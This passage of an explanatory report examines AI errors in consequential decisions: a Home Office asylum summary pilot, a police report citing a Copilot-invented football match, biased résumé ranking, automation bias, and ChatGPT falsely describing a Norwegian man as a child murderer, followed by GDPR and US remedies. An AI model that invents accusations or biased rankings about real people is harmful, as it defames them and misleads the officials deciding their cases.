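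The pilot found no sign that the remaining summaries led to worse decisions. A check of sample decisions gave similar results with and without the tool, and reviewers traced none of the faults they found to the tool. In interviews, 11 users said the summaries had not influenced them. However, the test group logged only 334 cases. If faulty summaries had changed one decision in a hundred, that would be about three cases, which a sample could easily have missed. Users may also not notice when a summary influences them, because it shapes what they look for in the transcript.

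About 23% of users, apparently six of the 26 survey respondents, were not fully confident in the summaries. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, so checking a statement meant searching the transcript. The Home Office had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple.

The results also don't show who would suffer from the errors. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, notes that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the 9% were distributed by nationality, language or complexity. The department found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but had too few cases to test every group. If the model does worse on interviews conducted through an interpreter, the rate for some applicants could be much higher than the 9% average.

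EIN, an immigration law information service, reports on a legal opinion that questions whether the department's AI tools are lawful. The lawyers understood that the department neither tells applicants about the AI nor shows them its output. This allegation concerns procedure and does not establish that anyone was refused asylum because of a summary. According to an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the department had not yet put the summary tool into operation.

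In April 2026 a member of parliament asked how the department would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers. The minister, Norris, replied in *Asylum* (2026) that the tool only assists caseworkers and cannot decide a claim. This differs from MiDAS, but the protection depends on whether caseworkers still read the transcript as carefully as before.

### The football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without any Maccabi fans in the stadium. A safety advisory group convened by the city council had excluded them on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. In a report to the group, the police cited a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

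The force changed its explanation several times. According to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the chief constable first blamed "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026 he said that the force did not use AI and had found the reference to the match through a Google search. Six days later he wrote to the committee that the reference had come from Microsoft Copilot. Evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not initially told him about it.

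The invented match did not cause the original ban. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), established that the group had decided on 16 October and that the match appeared only in a report of 24 October, when the group reconsidered the question. The police watchdog IOPC nevertheless says that report underpinned the decision, a description that fits the later reconsideration better than the original vote.

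Other AI-generated claims may have played a larger part. The committee found that a police letter of 10 October, sent before the vote, contained questionable statements about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam. Some of these came from an AI search, though the committee does not say which. The letter said that people had been thrown into the river, and the later report blamed Maccabi fans. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that the only person thrown into the water was a Maccabi supporter, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Whatever its source, the claim presented a victim as an attacker, the same kind of error as describing the court reporter Martin Bernklau as a criminal.

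Cooke concluded that the police had looked for evidence that fitted what they already believed about the fans. The committee also criticised the advisory group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. Many official bodies took part, but the group did not challenge the police enough. The police did not do even basic checks, such as searching for the result of the West Ham match, which would have exposed the invention.

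The error, the ban and the damage to relations with Birmingham's Jewish community are all documented, but nobody has shown that the fans would have been admitted without the AI-generated claims. The police also had genuine intelligence about tension in the city and threats to the visitors. In August 2026 the IOPC announced it was investigating five people, including a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It stressed that the investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

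### Hiring, housing and credit

Researchers have measured systematic errors more thoroughly in hiring than in other private decisions, using tests with fictional applicants. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Résumé Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan replaced the names on more than 500 real résumés with ones associated with particular groups, then had three language models rank the résumés for real job descriptions. The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. These models turn text into numbers for searching, and a chatbot assessing the same résumés might behave differently.

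Like the earlier name-swapping tests, this one measured an error, not whether anyone missed out on a job because of it. To establish harm, researchers would need to know which employers used such a model, how closely recruiters followed its ranking and whom they would otherwise have interviewed. Employers hold nearly all of this information, so lawsuits are one of the few ways to obtain it.

In the best-known US suit, Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs, alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed him to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants. The judge did not rule on whether the software discriminated.

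In January 2026, two job seekers sued the company Eightfold, alleging that it secretly compiled and scored profiles of applicants. They argue that these profiles are consumer reports under US credit reporting law, which would give applicants a right to see and dispute them. Eightfold denied collecting information in the way they describe.

Tenants have brought similar claims. SafeRent, a company that scores rental applicants, agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million to settle a suit over its treatment of Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers. The plaintiffs said the score relied on credit history and ignored the voucher, which guarantees the landlord much of the rent. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. If the claim is right, the score was based on incomplete data, but a landlord could mistake the score for a neutral fact about the tenant.

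The allegations in these suits are mainly about scoring and selection, not about facts that a language model invented about an applicant. They do not show how often hallucinations affect decisions about jobs, homes or loans.

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Agencies and companies often answer these concerns by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. How much this helps depends on how often reviewers reject wrong advice. They may fail to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

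*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, asked 528 people to choose candidates for job interviews, with recommendations that appeared to come from an AI system. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, people chose equally qualified White and non-White candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, people followed them about 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters with a job at stake, who might take more care but might also have far more applications to read.

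Expertise reduces the influence of wrong AI suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct but in only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. All of them could have noticed the mistakes, because they had the images in front of them.

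Studies of government decisions are less clear. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. A group of 1,345 civil servants tested soon after the childcare benefits affair did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, deference is not inevitable, though the effect of a scandal may wear off.

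The fraud example shows how much independent review can achieve. Suppose reviewers examine all 5,850 flagged claims and judge 80% of them correctly, among innocent and guilty claimants alike. The second row assumes that they accept the flag in half the cases and judge the rest with the same accuracy.

| Reviewers | Innocent people still accused | People correctly accused | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
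| Judge every case independently | 990 | 720 | 58% |
| Accept half of the flags without checking | 2,970 | 810 | 79% |

Careful review clears 3,960 innocent people, but most of those still accused are innocent because so many innocent people were flagged in the first place. When reviewers accept half of the flags without checking them, three times as many innocent people remain accused as after careful review.

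Michigan's figures are consistent with this. Findings with some human involvement were wrong about half as often as fully automated ones, but their error rate was still very high, at 44%. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how much the staff helped.

The asylum pilot suggests a better form of review. Its specialists were assigned specifically to check summaries for accuracy, and they stopped 9% from reaching a caseworker. They were not deciding the claims themselves, and they did not have to trust the output to finish their work on time. The evaluation does not report how many faults they missed, so the error rate after review cannot be calculated from this result. A social worker whose transcription tool has deleted the recording is much less able to check the output.

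### People make mistakes too

Officials also make errors without AI, and a fair comparison has to include them. The police report on Maccabi contained several that nobody has attributed to Copilot. It said that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200. They had mentioned 5,000 only when talking about a different match in Paris. The chief constable later called the figure a "professional assumption".

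Asylum decisions made without AI are often wrong as well. In recent years, UK tribunals have allowed roughly half of the asylum appeals they decided, although some of those appeals succeeded because of new evidence. A tired caseworker can also miss a sentence in a long transcript. The Home Office did not measure how often this happens, so nobody can say whether the summaries, 9% of which were faulty, are more or less reliable than human reading. Its comparison of final decisions is more relevant, but a pilot of this size could detect only a large difference.

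The Home Office claims mainly to save time. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. Those with the search tool spent 37 minutes less per case looking for information about countries. Faster work could also help applicants, who may wait a long time for a decision.

Saving 23 minutes on each of 10,000 cases would free about 3,800 hours. At the pilot's error rate, about 900 of the summaries would be faulty, and someone would have to check all 10,000 to find them. The evaluation does not report how long the specialists' checks took. If a check takes more than 23 minutes, the department loses time overall, and if the department stops checking to save that time, the pilot's reassuring results no longer apply. Linking each statement to the relevant passage of the transcript, which some users already wanted, would probably make checking faster.

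Agencies can also count a saving before they know what the errors will cost. Robodebt, a scheme meant to recover public money, brought in A$751 million, which the government then promised to return, and the two settlements cost it another A$660.5 million. SBS News gives the total cost as more than A$2.4 billion. That is very close to the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.763 billion in withdrawn debts, so it apparently includes money the government was never entitled to. Even without those debts, the scheme lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

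## Can a person find and correct a false output?

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, found false claims about himself when he asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the privacy organisation filed on his behalf, nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But an acquaintance might have believed the answer, because it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, and the age gap between the two sons was close to the real one.

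Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. noyb also filed a complaint on his behalf, which its case page still listed as pending 20 months later, in November 2026. European law gives people the right to see and correct information about themselves, but its drafters mostly had stored records in mind, and a chatbot's answer may not exist until somebody asks the question.

### Discovering and proving the answer

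Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can demand a copy of the data an organisation processes about them and any available information about its source. This works well for a customer database, and an AI company can search its account records in the same way. However, a false accusation generated by the company's model may exist only in someone else's conversation with it, which a search of the accused person's account records may miss.

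Max Schrems, noyb's founder, asked OpenAI for access to his personal data after ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for him. The privacy blog datenschutz notizen reports that OpenAI sent him only account information. OpenAI replied again in June 2024, but *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's log of the case, describes that reply as apparently still incomplete. The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, sees a gap in the law here and has proposed an addition to Article 15 of the GDPR.

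People can have difficulty getting access to their profiles even when a company sells them. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes Whitebridge AI, a Lithuanian company that sells "reputation reports" on people with an online presence. The reports include AI-generated lists of personality traits. According to noyb, the company refuses access requests and offers to sell people the reports about themselves.

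Most people can therefore only check by asking the assistants about themselves, and a few clean answers are weak evidence that the rest will be clean. Suppose 2% of a model's answers to a certain question contain an accusation against Tomas V., the fictional clerk. If he asks ten times, he has only an 18% chance of seeing it, and he would need to ask 149 times for a 95% chance. If 1,000 other people ask once each, about 20 of them will see it.

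The same arithmetic makes it hard to verify a correction. If the company announces a fix and Tomas then gets 30 clean answers, this is weak evidence that the fix worked, because he would have had a 55% chance of the same result without it. The company can test the fix better because it can run the question thousands of times.

Models also change while a complaint is under way. By the time noyb filed Holmen's complaint, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, which made the false story less likely to reappear. His evidence was a permanent link to the original conversation. A saved conversation is better evidence than a screenshot of one sentence because it includes the user's question, which shows whether the user suggested the accusation.

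### Whom to ask

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Holmen's complaint names the American company OpenAI OpCo. noyb argued that OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which opened in September 2023, mainly employed sales and customer staff and had no real power over the model. If so, Norway's authority could have handled the case itself.

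The distinction matters because, under the "one-stop shop" rule, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Norway's authority forwarded Holmen's complaint to the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), which was leading the case by June 2025. noyb filed Schrems' complaint in Austria on 29 April 2024. The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement, and the case reached a complaint-handling unit in Dublin on 20 January 2025, almost nine months after filing. It was still pending in December 2025.

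noyb suspects that OpenAI opened the Irish office to benefit from a regulator known for inaction. The law professor Pesch, in *AI hot mess*, likewise calls the DPC notoriously friendly to the companies it supervises, but also points to its large fines, including €530 million for TikTok. In September 2026 the DPC published an account of its supervision of AI, the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). Its observations on AI have separate headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy.

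Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds a product on another's model. A recruiter might use screening software from a supplier that rents its language model from OpenAI. HmbBfDI holds that people can direct claims about inputs and outputs to the provider or deployer responsible for the system, but that a deployer is not responsible for the developer's unlawful training. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, considers joint responsibility possible, because the provider shapes the output through training while the user can barely influence it. If two companies are joint controllers, the person can exercise their rights against either one. The recruiter is the obvious place for Tomas to start, because it made the decision and holds his file.

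### What the law requires

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, taking into account their purpose in processing it. Several individual rights support this principle, but each is difficult to apply to a chatbot.

| Right | What a person can demand | Difficulty with a chatbot |
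|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | a copy of the data and their source | the answer may not exist yet, or may have no source |
| Rectification (Article 16) | correction of false data and completion of incomplete data | the model has no entry to edit |
| Erasure (Article 17) | deletion on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing | blocking a name leaves the model unchanged |
| Restriction (Article 18) | a pause in most uses while the controller checks disputed data | the company needs a filter to pause answers about one person |

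A controller normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two months in complex cases. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information.

#### Is a warning enough?

The *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) presents the preliminary views of a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities cooperate. The taskforce applied the accuracy principle to outputs. It welcomed warnings that ChatGPT's text may be wrong, but concluded that "they are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in TechRadar's *EU ChatGPT Taskforce*. It also called for rights that people can easily exercise. According to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, OpenAI suggested that people request erasure where ChatGPT's complexity made rectification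 unfeasible.

Christakis, a law professor writing for the privacy association IAPP before the end of 2024, warns against demanding absolute accuracy, because fines for every wrong birthday, even a harmless one, could make AI services expensive or keep them out of Europe. Christakis prefers the approach of the UK's data protection regulator, which ties the required accuracy to a system's purpose. Under that approach, a tool for legal or medical work must be much more accurate than one for writing fiction.

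This distinction is sensible for separate products, but it doesn't settle the case of a general assistant, which people use for both. The question a user asks is a better guide to purpose. Someone who types "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" wants facts, and the answer Holmen received read like a news report. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen makes a related distinction at an earlier step, arguing that whether a hallucination is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. The answer about Holmen should easily qualify as personal data on that test.

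#### Do the rights extend to the model?

In its 2024 paper, HmbBfDI argued that people's rights apply only to inputs and outputs because a model stores no personal data. The authority has apparently changed its mind. Pesch reports, citing two people who attended, that the Hamburg commissioner abandoned this position at a court hearing about Meta's AI training on 22 May 2025. Five days later, the authority wrote in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that models irrevocably incorporate their training data.

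The EDPB had already taken a different view in an opinion of December 2024. According to the law firm Loschelder (2025), the board considers a model to be covered by the GDPR if its developers designed it to provide personal data about people in the training set. For other models, coverage depends on how likely it is that someone could extract such data. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that models memorise personal data and that the GDPR therefore continues to apply after training. In January 2026, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), two officials of Germany's federal authority, also stated in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* that people can extract personal data from language models.

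The dispute matters most for true information, such as a private phone number that a model has memorised. If the model contains personal data, the person can ask the developer to remove the number from the model as well as from its answers. The dispute matters less for an invented murder, which may not appear anywhere in the training data. Both sides agree that the law covers the false statement once the system produces it, and that output is what Holmen needs protection from.

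#### Harms that accuracy does not cover

An accurate answer can also harm someone. Pesch points out that a model may reveal information that a person has had deleted from a website or removed from search results. Such an answer can undermine the right to erasure. Pesch also wants regulators to pay more attention to models that help make decisions, where bias in the training data may affect the outcome. The care summaries that played down women's needs contained few false statements, so a right to correct false statements would have helped those women very little.

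### What a company can change

#### Filters

The quickest measure is an output filter, a separate program that checks an answer before the user sees it. Christakis describes systems that recognise personal names and suppress answers about people whose removal requests the company has approved. The German digital industry association BVDW (2025) considers such blocking an effective substitute for correction and compares it to removing results from search engines.

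A name filter takes little effort, but it blocks true statements as well as false ones and affects everyone with the same name, unless the system can tell them apart. It may also miss a misspelled name or a description such as "the founder of noyb". OpenAI told Schrems that it could prevent the wrong birth date only by blocking all information about him, which it refused to do because he is a public figure. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI also told him it could not stop ChatGPT from producing the wrong date. For a court reporter such as Martin Bernklau, a complete block may stop the false statements but harm him in another way, by hiding true information about him.

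A filter for a particular claim would avoid most of these problems. It could block "Holmen murdered his sons" and allow other answers. The system would need to recognise the accusation in other words and languages, and to distinguish it from a sentence that denies it. That takes more computation and will cause some mistakes. But the restriction would be much narrower, similar to the German court orders against specific statements by Google.

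#### Unlearning and further training

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. HmbBfDI says that current technology cannot do this, while Pesch calls it laborious but usually possible. Part of the disagreement is about how much effort is required. Training a new model without a document certainly removes its influence, but the DSK considers that complete retraining may require disproportionate effort. Methods that require less effort change the existing parameters and leave more doubt about whether the information is gone. German federal guidance, as summarised by the law firm Loschelder (2026), still describes personal information in a model as difficult to identify, change or remove.

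Pesch mentions that removing one person's data can also harm other people by making the remaining data easier to extract. A filter may therefore sometimes serve those affected better than removal.

Unlearning works best for data errors, such as the misprinted article about Tomas. It works poorly for inventions, because there is no false document to unlearn. Removing the true documents about Holmen might even leave the model with less information about him. noyb instead asks for an order requiring OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him. Fine-tuning could train the model to answer that it has no information. It would still alter parameters that the model uses for everything else, so the developer would have to test for side effects after each correction or batch of corrections.

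Neither measure affects copies outside the developer's control. noyb makes this point about Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download. Meta can release a corrected version, but it can hardly recall the old ones.

#### Better sources

An assistant that searches the web can use a correct page without any change to its parameters. This remedy works well for public figures, whose birthdays and jobs appear in reliable sources, but less well for private people, who may have to publish personal details first.

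Publicity about the complaint has made the truth about Holmen easier to find, but it has also created many pages that contain both his name and the word "murder". An assistant that interprets these pages correctly will describe the accusation as false. But models trained on them could also learn a stronger association between his name and murder, much as they may associate court reporters with crime. Nobody has measured this effect for his name.

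#### Declining questions about private people

A developer could also train an assistant to decline factual questions about people who are not publicly known, unless it finds a reliable source. This is the only measure here that helps people who never learn about the false answer, and it doesn't require a list of complainants or proof of harm.

Refusals leave some legitimate questions unanswered, such as a tenant's question about a landlord. The developer also has to decide who counts as private, and Claude's error about Andrej Karpathy's papers suggests that models misclassify half-familiar names. Refusing still seems the better default when the model would otherwise guess about a criminal record, because the user can look for the information elsewhere and the person described often cannot undo the accusation.

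### When a profile leads to a decision

Someone who loses a job or a benefit because of a profile needs a way to contest the decision as well as correct the output. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

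The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a company can have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score. The same reasoning could apply to a language model's rating of an applicant if recruiters nearly always follow that rating, but the applicant would have to show that they do.

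Credit scores also show that such a judgement can rest on very little data. In Austria, the agency CRIF calculates most people's scores from a few details such as address, age and gender, according to noyb. A low score can prevent someone from getting a phone or electricity contract. More than 2,400 people gave noyb their CRIF data, which contained over 28,000 scores. Men scored significantly worse than women, and people in cities worse than people in the countryside. This does not prove that the scores are wrong, so noyb set out to compare them with people's finances. A person judged on a chatbot's profile of them has the same difficulty finding out which details counted, although CRIF's score is not generative AI.

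#### The right to an explanation

Article 15 also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. It ruled that the company must explain, in a way the person can understand, which data it used and how, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might help to explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

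That suggestion suits language models, because the reasons they generate for their own ratings are unreliable. Instead of relying on those reasons, the recruiter could run Tomas's application through the model repeatedly, with and without the employment gap, and tell him whether the rating changed. Researchers use a similar method when they swap names in hiring tests.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. The right can apply even if a person made the final decision. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make automated decisions easier to justify under a contract.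 Since February 2026, the UK's version of Article 22 has allowed solely automated decisions in more circumstances, with tighter limits for sensitive data, provided that people can challenge them and obtain human intervention.

#### Disputing a report in the United States

US law has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act provides a remedy that would work well against hallucinations. It applies to companies that assemble reports on people for decisions about matters such as credit, insurance, housing and employment. An employer who plans to reject an applicant because of such a report must first give the applicant a copy. The applicant can then dispute an error, and the reporting company normally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete any disputed information that is inaccurate, incomplete or cannot be verified.

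Under this rule, Tomas would not have to prove that he was never convicted. If a model had invented the conviction, the company would find no court record to support it and would have to delete the claim. The procedure works less well for a rating such as "unreliable", which no record can confirm or refute.

The Act's limited scope is the main obstacle. It probably does not cover a chatbot's answer to a curious neighbour, or an employer who uses a model to assess applications without buying a report from another company. In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that the Act can cover background dossiers and algorithmic scores that employers buy, but withdrew this guidance in May 2025. The statute did not change, so courts still have to decide what it covers, as in the suit against Eightfold.
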